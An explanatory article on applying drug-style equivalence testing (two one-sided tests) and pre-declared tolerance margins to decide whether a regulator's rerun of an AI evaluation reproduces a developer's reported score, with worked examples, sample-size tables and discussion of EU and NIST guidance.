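# Equivalence testing and pre-declared tolerance margins for reproducing AI evaluation results

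## When a regulator reruns an evaluation and gets a different score

Equivalence testing is a statistical method for showing that two quantities are close enough to count as the same for some practical purpose. Drug regulators use it to decide whether a generic medicine delivers about the same amount of active ingredient into the blood as the original, at about the same rate. People who check AI developers' safety claims now face a similar decision. When a developer reports a model's test score and a regulator repeats the test, the two scores almost never agree exactly, so someone has to decide whether they match. For now, the official guidance on how to decide is mostly qualitative.

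### What a score is and why it moves

An evaluation is a set of tasks used to measure what a model can do, such as answer graduate-level chemistry questions or find the flaw in a piece of software. Each task is an item, and in the simple case the tester marks it right or wrong. One pass of the model through all the items is a run, and the run's score is the share of items the model got right. Differences between scores are measured in percentage points, or points, so 62% and 60% differ by 2 points. In a rerun, an outside party repeats the developer's evaluation on the same model.

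Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) observe in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* that evaluations are the foundation of the safety frameworks at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A developer may treat a model as dangerous enough to need extra safeguards if it scores above a set level, called a capability threshold.

Two honest runs of one model differ mainly because a language model picks each word partly at random from a weighted list of candidates, so the same question can get a right answer in one run and a wrong answer in another. Lowering a setting called temperature reduces this randomness. However, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026) that outputs vary even at temperature zero, for example because of how a provider's computers group incoming requests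 into batches. The Network brings together nine countries and the EU to work on methods for testing AI.

Drawing on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools) frequently succeed at a task on one run and fail at it on the next under identical conditions. Paskov and colleagues cite an earlier case in which ten runs of one science-question evaluation gave noisy results even though nobody had changed the wording.

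Suppose an evaluation has 400 items. A model always gets the same 200 right and the same 104 wrong, and has a 50% chance of getting each of the other 96 right. Its average score over many runs is 62%, but two runs with nothing changed between them will differ by 2 points or more over a quarter of the time. A second model that always failed the same 152 items would score 62% on every run. A tester cannot tell from the headline score alone which kind of model they have.

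Innocent differences in set-up can also change the score, and the International Network lists several. Two companies may serve the same model with materially different capabilities because one of them, to save on computing, limits how much text the model can take in or stores its internal numbers at lower precision (quantisation). The developer may have let the model reason for longer before answering, or allowed it several attempts per item. Free-text answers are often marked by another language model, which can be inconsistent. Repeating the runs and averaging the scores reduces random variation but does not correct a wrong setting.

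### Standard errors, intervals and the ordinary test

In the same example, the developer reports 62% on the 400 items and the regulator gets 60%. How much of the 2-point gap could be due to chance?

The standard error is the usual measure of how far a result is likely to stray by chance. Roughly two results in three fall within one standard error of the true value, which here means the average over endless repetitions. For the coin-toss model above, the standard error is 1.2 points for one run and 1.7 points for the difference between two runs. But an evaluator who has only the total scores cannot tell how many items are coin tosses, and so uses a textbook formula, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n the number of items. With p = 0.62 and n = 400, the formula gives 2.4 points, and it gives the same for the regulator's 60%. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the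 sum of the squares of these two figures, or 3.4 points.

The textbook figure is twice as large because it also includes variation from the choice of items, since a different 400 questions on the same subject would have produced a somewhat different score. According to the Princeton researchers, the American draft guidance they were commenting on separates this from variation caused by the model's random choice of answers. In a rerun both parties use the same items, so the choice of items doesn't contribute to the difference between their scores, and 3.4 points is too large. The evaluator needs repeated runs or item-by-item results to know by how much.

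A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the observed gap. Intervals built this way contain the true difference 95 times in 100. The true difference is the gap that would remain if both parties repeated their runs forever. It is zero if they are testing the same model in the same way, but not if their set-ups differ or something is wrong with the developer's number. Using the textbook standard error, the interval here runs from −4.8 to +8.8 points, where a negative value would mean that the regulator's true score is higher.

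Most researchers first use the ordinary significance test. It tests an assumption, called the null hypothesis, which in this case is that there is no true difference. The p-value is how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one if that assumption were true. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if the p-value is below 5%. In the example the p-value is about 56%, so the gap is far from significant.

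A test can fail to find a difference because it was too weak to detect one, so a non-significant result does not establish that the scores match. If the evaluation were cut to 50 items, and the model got 31 right in the developer's run and 25 in the regulator's, the 12-point gap between 62% and 50% would not be significant (p ≈ 0.22). This gives a developer who wants a match an incentive to offer the regulator as few items as possible. Very large evaluations have the opposite problem. With 20,000 items, the difference between 61% and 60% is significant (p ≈ 0.04), although it is hard to think of a safety decision that should depend on one percentage point.

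The ordinary test checks whether two set-ups differ at all, but a regulator needs to know whether the difference is small enough to accept. Almost any two set-ups differ slightly, and enough data will always show that they do. The ordinary test also puts the burden of proof on whoever alleges a discrepancy, which is odd when the rerun is meant to confirm a safety claim.

### What a rerun is supposed to settle

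People use "reproduce" to mean obtaining the reported number again, repeating the work as an outsider using only the developer's documentation, or confirming that the conclusion the developer drew from the number still holds. A rerun can succeed at one of these and fail at another.

Suppose a developer reports a score of 62% and concludes that its model falls below a capability threshold of 75%. If the regulator's rerun gives 54%, the score has not been reproduced and somebody should find out why, but the conclusion still holds. If the threshold were 63% and the rerun gave 64%, the scores would be only 2 points apart but on opposite sides of the threshold, so the rerun would not support the developer's conclusion. The regulator might also get exactly 62%, but only after a week of emails about which prompt the developer had used, in which case the score was reproduced but the documentation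 was inadequate.

A tolerance margin can help a regulator judge whether the score and the conclusion have been reproduced, though the two may need different margins. It helps little with documentation, which requires the settings to be written down. Poor documentation also makes the score and conclusion harder to check, because when a setting is missing, nobody can tell whether a gap between scores comes from the model, the developer's reporting or the regulator's guess at how to run the test.

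### What the current rules provide

The European Union has gone furthest in giving a public authority the power to run such tests itself. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, as it stood on the European Commission's *Article 92* page in July 2026, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose AI model to check a provider's compliance when the information it has requested is insufficient. It may also do so to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and a provider that refuses access faces fines.

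The article gives the AI Office the power to test but no rule for deciding when its result agrees with the provider's. It leaves the detailed arrangements to implementing acts, and an EU procedural regulation followed in 2026. Paskov and colleagues, writing before the procedures existed, thought that evaluation results might plausibly lead to demands for new safeguards, removal of a model from the market or, in extreme cases, fines.

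The Code of Practice of July 2025 is the closest thing to a standard for the evaluations themselves. The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes it as a voluntary tool that providers can use to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) requires evaluations to be reproducible, defined as the ability to obtain "consistent model evaluation results" with the same data, techniques, code and conditions. Paskov and colleagues had offered a nearly identical definition in 2024.

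The definition gives no number for how consistent the results must be. It lists ways a provider may demonstrate reproducibility, including "successful" reproductions by independent third parties, but without defining "successful". The chapter covers statistics in more detail under a separate heading, internal validity (roughly, freedom from methodological flaws). The suggested evidence there includes large enough samples, repeated runs, and measures of statistical significance and power, which is the chance that a test will detect a difference of a given size if there is one. These are sensible things to ask for, but as the 50-item example showed, testing for significance is the wrong way to establish that two results agree.

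Samwald and colleagues come closer to the idea of a margin in Appendix 2.2, which covers a different comparison, between a new model and an older "safe reference model". One condition for treating the new model as similarly safe is that its scores on relevant benchmarks are all lower than or equal to the older model's, "within a negligible margin of error". The provider must also allow for measurement error and missing information by building in "a sufficiently wide safety margin". These requirements seem to conflict. The first lets a new model score slightly higher and still pass, while the second, on its most natural reading, requires extra caution when the measurements are noisy. Without figures, it is hard to say which should take precedence in a given case. A provider whose model qualifies as similarly safe does not have to bring in independent external evaluators for that risk, so a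 generous reading of "negligible" can mean that no rerun takes place.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft of its voluntary guide, AI 800-2, on January 30, 2026 and invited comments until the end of March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The International Network's July document still cites that initial draft. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*, reports that the guide recommends confidence intervals or standard errors so that readers do not take scores as absolute. NIST's announcement, Smith's summary and the Princeton comment do not mention a tolerance for reruns. In a related publication, AI 800-3, NIST used results from 22 models on three benchmarks to argue for a statistical model that often measures the uncertainty of scores more precisely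 than current techniques. Better error bars would make any comparison more reliable, but they would not determine how large a difference is acceptable.

The International Network's guide briefly addresses comparison with a developer's score, as a way to catch evaluators unknowingly testing a degraded copy of a model. It advises checking that results are "broadly consistent" with the developer's scores and investigating "substantial discrepancies", but defines neither phrase. It also suggests making this check on the exploratory set, a handful of items set aside for early experiments, and elsewhere puts the size of that set at perhaps two to five. With five items, the score can only move in steps of 20 percentage points, so the check will catch a badly broken model and not much else. The guide was not meant to establish how close the scores should be, since it places the interpretation of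 results outside its scope.

A single tolerance for all evaluations would not make sense, because they range from multiple-choice tests to studies of whether a chatbot helps novices in a laboratory. Paskov and colleagues also warn that rigid standards could hold back a field whose methods change quickly. These seem like good reasons to keep the wording loose rather than write "3 points" into law, but they are weaker reasons against making the evaluator choose a figure for each evaluation before running it. Without that figure, people end up deciding what "consistent" means after they have seen both scores and know which reading suits them.

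Existing guidance already partly supports declaring tolerance margins in advance. The International Network's glossary describes preregistration, in which researchers fix their approach before they collect data, as best practice for AI evaluations. The guide also recommends choosing the number of items with a power analysis, which requires researchers to first specify a difference worth detecting.

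### The proposal

The proposal is to borrow the drug regulators' procedure. Before the rerun, someone declares a margin, which is the largest true difference in scores that will count as a match. The evaluator then reverses the usual burden of proof by assuming that the true difference is at least as large as the margin, and declares a match only if the data are strong enough to reject that assumption. To decide, the evaluator computes a 90% confidence interval for the difference. The verdict is "match" if the interval lies wholly inside the margin, "mismatch" if it lies wholly outside, and "undecided" if it crosses the edge.

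With the textbook standard error, the 90% interval for the difference between the 62% and 60% scores runs from −3.7 to +7.7 points. This extends beyond a declared margin of 5 points in either direction, so a result that the ordinary test would have accepted is now undecided. If the regulator has enough item-level data to establish that the standard error is 1.7 points, the interval narrows to −0.8 to +4.8 points, and the same two scores match. The 50-item rerun could not pass with any standard error, because its 12-point gap is itself larger than the margin.

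## Statistical theory: how the two one-sided tests work

Drug statisticians developed the two one-sided tests procedure (TOST) to correct a common mistake in comparing generic drugs with the originals. Many researchers ran an ordinary significance test and took a non-significant difference as evidence that the generic was equivalent to the original. The 50-item rerun illustrated the same mistake.

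### An earlier fix and its flaw

Most of them also checked the test's power. *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (Schuirmann, 1987) describes the usual rule. A drug passed if its difference from the original was not significant at the 5% level and the study had an estimated power of at least 80% to detect a difference as large as the agreed limit. The reasoning was that a study this sensitive would probably have detected a difference that large, so if it found no significant difference, the true difference must be smaller.

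An AI evaluator could easily end up using the power approach by judging a rerun on significance and power alone, since the EU's Code of Practice lists both among its suggested evidence.

Schuirmann, who worked at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), illustrated the problem with the power approach using a small study (about 12 volunteers) and a limit of 20 units in either direction. If the observed difference is 10 units and its standard error is 6, the drug passes. If the standard error is only 2, the drug fails, because the same difference is now five standard errors from zero and therefore significant. Yet the more precise study is much better evidence of equivalence. Its 90% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 14 units, well inside the limit, while the noisier study's interval extends slightly above 20. Better data therefore make equivalence harder to show, and a perfectly precise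 study would pass only if the two products were identical.

The power approach also failed to control the risk of passing drugs that differ too much. Some users assumed that this risk was 5%, like the significance level, and others that it was 20%, because they had required 80% power. Schuirmann calculated that the maximum risk was about 6% with 12 volunteers, nearly 10% with about 42 and 12% with about 102, and that it would approach 20% as studies grew. In very precise studies the risk was almost zero, but many drugs within the limit also had almost no chance of passing. For example, when the limit was eight standard errors from zero, a drug whose true difference was 60% of the limit almost never passed.

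### Reversing the burden of proof

Schuirmann's preferred method reverses the burden of proof, and the same mathematics works for a rerun. Let θ be the true difference in scores (developer's minus regulator's) and δ the declared margin. The null hypothesis is that the difference is too large:

H₀: θ ≤ −δ or θ ≥ +δ

The alternative, which the evaluator has to establish, is that it lies inside the margin:

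H₁: −δ < θ < +δ

The null hypothesis covers differences that are too large in either direction, so the evaluator runs a separate test against each edge of the margin. If d is the observed difference and SE its standard error, the two test statistics are:

t(lower) = (d + δ) / SE

t(upper) = (δ − d) / SE

Each test statistic is the number of standard errors between the observed difference and one edge of the margin. The evaluator declares a match only if both statistics reach a critical value, which is 1.645 for a 5% test with a large sample. In a small study the standard error is less certain, so the critical value is higher (1.81 in the 12-volunteer example).

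TOST reverses both of the power approach's conclusions in that example. With a standard error of 6, the observed difference of 10 is 1.67 standard errors inside the limit of 20, and the drug narrowly fails. With a standard error of 2, the difference is five standard errors inside the limit, and the drug passes easily.

Checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin gives the same answer as the two tests. The interval runs from d − 1.645 × SE to d + 1.645 × SE. t(upper) reaches 1.645 exactly when the top of the interval is no higher than the upper edge of the margin, and the lower test likewise passes when the bottom of the interval is no lower than the lower edge.

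A 5% false-match risk calls for a 90% interval, not the more familiar 95%, because a 90% interval leaves out 5% at each end and the true difference can only be beyond one end at a time. This holds only if the interval leaves out the same amount at both ends. A 90% interval that left out 9% at one end and 1% at the other would allow a false-match risk of up to 9%.

### Why two 5% tests do not make a 10% risk

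Using two tests in TOST does not raise the chance of falsely declaring equivalence, because the evaluator needs both to succeed, which is harder than passing either one. Running several tests usually does raise the chance of a false positive when a single success is enough. If a researcher tests 20 useless drugs at the 5% level and announces a discovery when any one of them succeeds, a false discovery is more likely than not.

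Suppose the margin is 5 points and the true difference is exactly 5, so a verdict of "match" would be false. With reasonably precise data, the lower test will nearly always correctly succeed, because the true difference is far above −5. A false match then depends on the upper test, which wrongly succeeds 5% of the time. The same argument applies in reverse if the true difference is −5. In Berger and Senn (2014), *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn's "Blood Simple" with a response by Senn*, Berger gives the general rule that if every test in a set must succeed, and each has an error risk of at most 5%, the overall risk is also at most 5%.

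*Efficient model-based Bioequivalence Testing* (2020) gives a formula for the false-match risk when the true difference is exactly at the edge of the margin and the standard error is known:

risk = 0.05 − Φ(1.645 − 2δ/SE)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity is less than x standard deviations above its average. With a margin of 5 points and a standard error of 1.6 points, the risk is almost exactly 5%. It falls to about 2.3% when the standard error is 2.8 points. At about 3.0 points it reaches zero, because the data are too noisy for any result to count as a match.

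### A rerun worked through

The running example (62% and 60% on 400 items, with a 5-point margin) was undecided when only the total scores were available. With the textbook standard error of 3.4 points, t(lower) is about 2.0, which is large enough to pass its test, but t(upper) is only about 0.9, which is too small.

That rerun could not have produced a match. Boulaguiem, Insolia and colleagues (2024), in *Multivariate Adjustments for Average Equivalence Testing*, point out that TOST can never show equivalence if the standard error is larger than the margin divided by the critical value. For a 5-point margin, the largest usable standard error is about 3.0 points, so at 3.4 the test would be inconclusive even if the two scores were identical.

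Now suppose the developer also releases its item-by-item results. The two runs agree on 360 items, with 224 right in both and 136 wrong in both. The other 40 are called discordant items, and the discordance rate is 10%. The model got 24 of them right only in the developer's run and 16 right only in the regulator's. This net loss of 8 items accounts for the whole 2-point gap.

The items on which the runs agree add nothing to the gap. If b is the number of items lost, c the number gained and n the total, the standard error for this paired comparison is:

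SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(40 − 64/400) / 400 ≈ 0.016

This is 1.6 points, less than half the figure from totals alone. The bioequivalence studies that Schuirmann analysed gain precision in the same way, because each volunteer takes both products at different times, so differences between people largely cancel out.

With the smaller standard error, t(lower) is 4.4 and t(upper) is 1.9. Both are above 1.645, and the 90% interval runs from −0.6 to +4.6 points, so the scores match.

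The match depends on accepting a 5% risk of a false match. To limit that risk to 2.5%, a regulator would use a 95% interval, which runs from −1.1 to +5.1 points, and the same data would be inconclusive. Berger and Senn agree that the FDA is somewhat inconsistent here, since its usual test for a new drug against a placebo carries an effective risk of 2.5% while bioequivalence testing allows 5%. An AI regulator would need to set this risk in advance, along with the margin.

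The table below applies the same 5-point margin to this rerun and three invented variations. "Lost" and "gained" count changes from the developer's run to the regulator's.

| Developer and regulator | Items | Data available | Standard error | 90% interval | Verdict | Ordinary 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62% and 60% | 400 | totals only | 3.4 | −3.7 to +7.7 | undecided | not significant |
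| 62% and 60% | 400 | 24 lost, 16 gained | 1.6 | −0.6 to +4.6 | match | not significant |
| 62% and 58% | 400 | 28 lost, 12 gained | 1.6 | +1.4 to +6.6 | undecided | significant |
| 62% and 52% | 400 | 56 lost, 16 gained | 2.1 | +6.6 to +13.4 | mismatch | significant |
| 62% and 60% | 4,000 | 240 lost, 160 gained | 0.5 | +1.2 to +2.8 | match | significant |

When the regulator gets 58%, the difference is probably real, but it could be 2 points or 6, so the verdict is "undecided" and the regulator needs more data. Schuirmann's own procedure has only two outcomes, equivalence shown or not shown, and he stresses that failing to show equivalence does not prove the products different. A verdict of "mismatch" requires positive evidence, which a result of 52% provides. The whole interval then lies beyond the margin, and if the true difference were within the margin, the chance of such a result would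 be at most about 5%.

In the 4,000-item rerun, the difference is both statistically significant (p < 0.001) and inside the margin. These two results are compatible. The set-ups do differ in some way, which the regulator may want to investigate, but the effect is almost certainly under 3 points. The power approach would pass the paired 400-item rerun, which has an estimated power of about 89% to detect a 5-point difference, and fail the 4,000-item rerun, even though the scores are the same and the larger rerun provides better evidence.

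The paired formula relies on a normal approximation, which is reasonable with 40 discordant items but poor with only a few. If two runs agreed on every item, the formula would give a standard error of zero, and the scores would count as matching under any margin, however small. An evaluator with few discordant items should use an exact method instead.

### Low power when the data are noisy

TOST often fails to show equivalence when it exists. Schuirmann found that when the limit is two standard errors from zero, two identical products have less than a 25% chance of passing. Brown, Hwang and Munk (1997), in *An Unbiased Test for the Bioequivalence Problem*, show that this chance falls towards zero as the noise grows. Statisticians call such a test biased, because equivalent products can have less than a 5% chance of passing.

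Brown and colleagues constructed an alternative to TOST that keeps the false-match risk at 5% and is always more likely to find a true match. The two tests agree when the data are precise, but the alternative accepts a wider range of results when the data are noisy. With a standard error of 55% of the margin, it nearly doubles the chance that two identical products will pass.

As the noise increases further, the range of acceptable results keeps widening, so with a large enough standard error an evaluator could declare a match whatever the observed difference. Perlman and Wu (1999) make fun of this in *The Emperor's New Tests*, with a fable in which a young statistician presents such a test to an emperor. The emperor asks about a study with a margin of 1, an observed difference of 0 and a standard error of 100,000. The test counts this as evidence of equivalence, even though the estimate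 is far too noisy to show that the true difference is within the margin.

Schuirmann had made a similar criticism of an earlier method by Hauck and Anderson, which calculates its p-value as the difference between the two one-sided p-values. If those are 0.44 and 0.40, the study has failed to rule out a large difference in either direction. TOST uses the larger value, 0.44, but Hauck and Anderson's method gives 0.04, which would count as a success.

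Brown and colleagues were not persuaded, and reported that they had looked for a fundamental argument against tests of this kind and found none. They also offered trimmed versions for people who dislike the odd results. In the 2014 exchange, Senn says it could be logical to accept equivalence even when the observed difference is outside the limit, but the decision-maker would have to be strongly inclined to accept beforehand and have access only to one small, almost free study. Senn could think of no realistic case like this, and did not see the FDA hurrying to replace TOST.

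The dispute matters less in practice than in theory. Brown and colleagues found that their test's advantage is negligible when the standard error is below 40% of the margin, or when the maximum power is above 80%. In the paired 400-item example the standard error is 32% of the margin, so using their test would gain almost nothing. If only the totals are available, the standard error is 69% of the margin, but the obvious remedy is to ask for the item-by-item results. Romano's *Optimal testing of equivalence hypotheses* (2005) also shows that for a fixed margin, no test has more power than TOST in very large samples when the true difference is close to the margin.

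Another reason to prefer TOST for AI reruns is that a developer can make a rerun noisier by withholding item-level results or allowing the regulator only a few items. This would help the developer under a test that becomes more lenient as noise increases, but under TOST it makes a match harder to get.

Bayesian methods, which combine the data with prior assumptions, also face the trade-off. In *Practical Implications of Equating Equivalence Tests*, Linde, Tendeiro and colleagues (2023) discuss one such method, the interval Bayes factor. They had earlier found it more powerful than TOST but also more prone to false positives. Campbell and Gustafson replied that the methods perform about equally once researchers calibrate them to the same false-positive rate.

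Low power becomes a bigger problem when a regulator reruns several evaluations and requires all of them to match. With the precision of the paired example, two identical set-ups have about an 87% chance of matching on one evaluation. If the results were independent, the chance of matching on all of five such evaluations would be about 50%.

A regulator could combine the five differences into one overall measure, but Boulaguiem and colleagues warn that small differences on most outcomes can then mask a large difference on one. They propose keeping the separate tests and raising the significance level of each until the overall risk of a false match rises to 5%. In their simulations, this gives more power than standard TOST.

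### Margins chosen after the result

The 5% guarantee holds only if nobody chooses the margin to fit the data. Campbell and Gustafson (2018), in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, take the extreme case of a researcher who gets a 90% interval from −0.2 to 0.5 and then picks a margin of 0.51. A researcher who always does this will always find equivalence, whatever the true difference is. In the running example, a developer who saw the totals-only interval end at 7.7 points could claim that 8 points had been a sensible margin all along.

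Campbell and Gustafson also simulated less blatant cases, in which researchers fitted the margin to the data in some studies and set it independently in others. False findings of equivalence became more frequent as the margins tracked the data more closely. They conclude that the margin must be independent of the data, and that declaring it in advance is one way to ensure this.

A margin applied after the results are known can sometimes still be independent of them. The makers of the inhaled insulin Afrezza had not declared a margin for showing that it was no worse than a rival treatment. The FDA's reviewer applied the usual margin for insulins, 0.4 percentage points on a measure of blood sugar, and the drug passed because its confidence interval ended at 0.3. The 0.4 margin was already standard, so the reviewer could not have invented it to fit the result. AI evaluation has no established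 margins of this kind, and for now a dated declaration is the most convincing evidence that a margin was not chosen to fit the result.

A margin chosen independently of the data can still be a bad one. The anticlotting drug ximelagatran met its pre-declared margin of 2 percentage points in two trials, but the FDA's advisers judged the margin too generous. The FDA refused approval, partly for that reason and partly because of possible liver damage.

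European drug regulators have advised that narrowing a margin afterwards is acceptable, and it seems safer than widening it. Campbell and Gustafson worry that this encourages researchers to declare the widest margin they can get away with and shrink it later. They also cite the statistician Tie-Hua Ng's calculation that if researchers claim the narrowest margin their data will support, an identical repeat study will confirm the claim only about half the time. A regulator who announced that the 62% and 60% scores "match to within 4.6 points" would be making such a claim.

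When an AI evaluation is rerun, the developer's score is usually known before anyone declares the margin. That score is part of the data being compared and has its own random error. If the evaluator bases the margin on it, for instance by setting a wider margin when the reported score is far below a capability threshold, the margin is not fully independent of the data and the 5% guarantee is only approximate.

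### Reporting a bound instead of a verdict

TOST does not determine how large the margin should be. Schuirmann left that to experts in medicine and biopharmaceutics rather than statisticians. The choice of margin can change the verdict, as in the paired example, which is a match with a margin of 5 points but undecided with a margin of 4.

Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, argue that margins are so hard to justify that regulators should generally stop demanding verdicts based on them. In a shorter article, they explain that a finding of equivalence means little if the margin is too large, but if it is too small, even a negligible difference may take an impractical amount of data to confirm. They propose that the evaluator instead report the smallest margin that the data support, which is a bound that the true difference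 falls below with at least 95% confidence. In the running example, this bound is 4.6 points with item-level results and 7.7 points without them.

Campbell and Gustafson objected that this is not really a test, since the data will always pass a margin derived from them. Koobs and Koning accept this but think it doesn't matter, because statistical methods should be judged by how useful they are for making decisions. A decision-maker can calculate the harm each possible decision would cause if the true difference equalled the bound. Koobs and Koning prove that, if harm increases with the true difference, the actual harm will exceed the calculated harm at most 5% of the time, whichever decision is chosen. Their example is a regulator recommending a daily limit for a food that contains a harmful substance. Every increase in concentration makes the food more harmful, so the regulator learns more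 from an upper bound on the concentration than from a pass or fail.

They consider a verdict against a fixed margin sufficient only when the consequences depend solely on which side of the margin the true difference lies. They suspect that such cases are rare, since otherwise people would not find margins so hard to choose. Lindley (1998), in *Decision Analysis and Bioequivalence Trials*, had already argued that judging bioequivalence is a decision rather than purely inference, and that weighing the losses can give seriously different results from the usual tests.

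Koobs and Koning are right that a bound carries more information, but a regulator still has to act on it. If a mismatch leads to an investigation and a match does not, someone must decide whether 4.6 points is small enough. Deciding after seeing the figure brings the same temptation as choosing a margin afterwards. It seems better to declare a margin in advance and report the bound as well, which takes no extra work because the test result and the bound come from the same interval.

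The paper's other proposal could help with undecided verdicts. A regulator who keeps adding runs and rechecking until the ordinary 90% interval fits inside the margin gets several chances at a false match, so the risk rises above 5%. Koobs and Koning avoid this with e-values, which measure evidence against a hypothesis and average at most 1 if it is true. An e-value of 20 or more counts as rejection at the 5% level. In their version of TOST, the evaluator calculates one e-value for each edge of the margin and uses the smaller. If the e-values are designed for repeated checking, the evaluator can check results as they arrive and stop at any point without raising the false-match risk. The resulting bound is usually looser than an ordinary test would give with the same data and a sample size fixed in advance.

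## Statistical theory: how the number of items and runs limits the margin

With item-by-item results, the 400-item rerun was precise enough to test a 5-point margin. It could not have passed a test with a 2-point margin, because TOST at that margin requires a standard error below about 1.2 points and the rerun's was 1.6. The smallest margin a rerun can test depends on the number of items, the number of runs and how often two runs disagree, and an evaluator can calculate it before running anything.

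### How many items a margin requires

Suppose the developer and the regulator have identical set-ups, so the true difference between their scores is zero. Under TOST, the scores match if the observed difference is at least 1.645 standard errors inside both edges of the margin. The observed difference falls within 1.28 standard errors of zero 80% of the time. For an 80% chance of a match, the margin therefore has to be at least 1.645 + 1.28, or about 2.93, standard errors in each direction.

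In a paired comparison with no true difference, the standard error is √(D/n), where n is the number of items and D is the discordance rate. Substituting this and solving for n gives:

n = (z(1 − α) + z(1 − β/2))² × D / δ²

As before, δ is the declared margin. The accepted risks of a false match and a missed match are α (here 5%) and β (here 20%, for 80% power). A normally distributed variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z(x) with probability x. The formula uses β/2 because chance can push the observed difference too far in either direction, and each direction accounts for half of the 20%. The two z values add up to about 2.93, and the square of their sum is about 8.56.

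The table shows the number of items needed if each side runs the evaluation once.

| Discordance rate | 5-point margin | 3-point margin | 2-point margin | 1-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 172 | 476 | 1,071 | 4,282 |
| 10% | 343 | 952 | 2,141 | 8,564 |
| 20% | 686 | 1,904 | 4,282 | 17,128 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many items. A regulator with only the total scores would need about 1,600 items, instead of 343, for a 5-point margin at a score of 62%.

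An evaluator with a fixed set of items can rearrange the formula to find the smallest margin that gives an 80% chance of a match, δ = 2.93 × √(D/n). With 10% discordance, this margin is about 9.3 points for 100 items, 4.6 for 400 and 2.1 for 2,000. The chance of a match falls quickly at smaller margins. With 100 items, the standard error is 3.2 points, so a 5-point margin can never produce a match.

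The evaluator also needs to estimate the discordance rate before the rerun, ideally from two earlier runs of the same model with the same set-up. If there are none, Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives a rule of thumb based on comparisons of more than 100,000 pairs of models. On many evaluations, the variance of the item-by-item difference between two models is close to p(1 − p), where p is the score. At a score of 62%, this corresponds to a discordance rate of about 24%, which would require about 800 items for a 5-point margin. This estimate is cautious because two runs of one model should usually agree more often than two different models do.

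### When the true difference is not zero

Identical set-ups are the best case. If the regulator's set-up truly scores 2 points lower, the nearer edge of a 5-point margin is only 3 points away, and the rerun has to be precise enough to rule out that edge. Writing θ for the true difference, the chance of a match is:

power = Φ((δ − θ)/SE − 1.645) + Φ((δ + θ)/SE − 1.645) − 1

A negative result means that no match is possible. The next table applies this to a 5-point margin, 10% discordance and 80% power.

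| True difference (points) | Items needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 343 |
| 1 | 404 |
| 2 | 685 |
| 3 | 1,532 |
| 4 | 6,084 |

If the true difference is 5 points, no number of items is enough to make a match likely, which is correct because a match would be false. An evaluator who chooses the number of items by assuming no true difference will often get an undecided verdict if the difference is actually 2 points. With 400 items, the rerun would then have only about a 60% chance of a match.

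When the true difference is clearly not zero, nearly all missed matches happen at the nearer edge. Planners therefore often use a shortcut that assigns all of β to that edge, replacing z(1 − β/2), which is 1.28, with z(1 − β), which is 0.84. *Exact calculation of power and sample size in bioequivalence studies* (Shen, Russek-Cohen and Slud, 2014) reviews textbook formulas that make this switch correctly, with one version for a true difference of zero and another for any other value.

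Using 0.84 in the formula when the true difference is assumed to be zero is an easy mistake. It gives 248 items for a 5-point margin instead of 343, which is 28% too few. The real power is then 60% instead of the intended 80%, because chance can cause a missed match 20% of the time in each direction. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) contains this error in its tables for checking whether a compressed model performs as well as the original, which assume a true difference of zero and 80% power but use 0.84. For MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, the tables give 2,164 items at a 2-point margin, but the correct figure is about 3,000.

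The shortcut also gives too few items when the true difference is close to zero. For a difference of 0.1 points, it gives 258 items, fewer than identical set-ups need. Calculating the power directly avoids both problems.

Even the direct calculation slightly overstates power in a small study, because it treats the standard error as known. Shen and colleagues derived the exact power for drug trials, most of which have fewer than 60 volunteers, and compared it with a textbook approximation common in standard software. In several cases the approximation gave sample sizes that were 10% to 20% too small. In one case with 50 volunteers, it gave a power of 80%, but the true power was 72%.

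### Repeating the runs

Running existing items again is often cheaper than writing new ones. If the items stay the same, averaging k independent runs on each side divides the standard error by √k, giving √(D/(nk)). By this formula, 100 items run five times by each side give the same standard error as 500 items run once. The table gives the margins that different combinations support with 10% discordance.

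| Items | 1 run per side | 5 runs per side | 10 runs per side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.1 points | 5.9 points | 4.1 points |
| 100 | 9.3 points | 4.1 points | 2.9 points |
| 400 | 4.6 points | 2.1 points | 1.5 points |
| 2,000 | 2.1 points | 0.9 points | 0.7 points |

Both sides have to repeat their runs. If the developer ran 100 items once and the regulator ran them five times, the supported margin would fall only from 9.3 to 7.2 points. More runs by the regulator could never bring the margin below 6.5 points, because the noise in the developer's single run would remain. A regulator who wants a narrow margin therefore needs either several runs from the developer or enough access to repeat the developer's exact set-up.

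The runs also have to be independent. If a provider stores answers and reuses them, five runs may contain little more information than one. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) lists stored answers and gradual changes in how a provider serves a model among the things that would violate its assumptions.

Repeated runs let the evaluator measure the noise directly instead of inferring it from discordance. This matters because some discordant items may not be noise at all. If the regulator's marking software always rejects an answer format that the developer's accepts, the affected items will differ on every run. That is part of the true difference on those items, and the paired formula overstates the uncertainty by treating it as chance. With k runs per side, the evaluator can instead use the spread of results within each item:

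SE² = Σ [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / ((k − 1) × n²)

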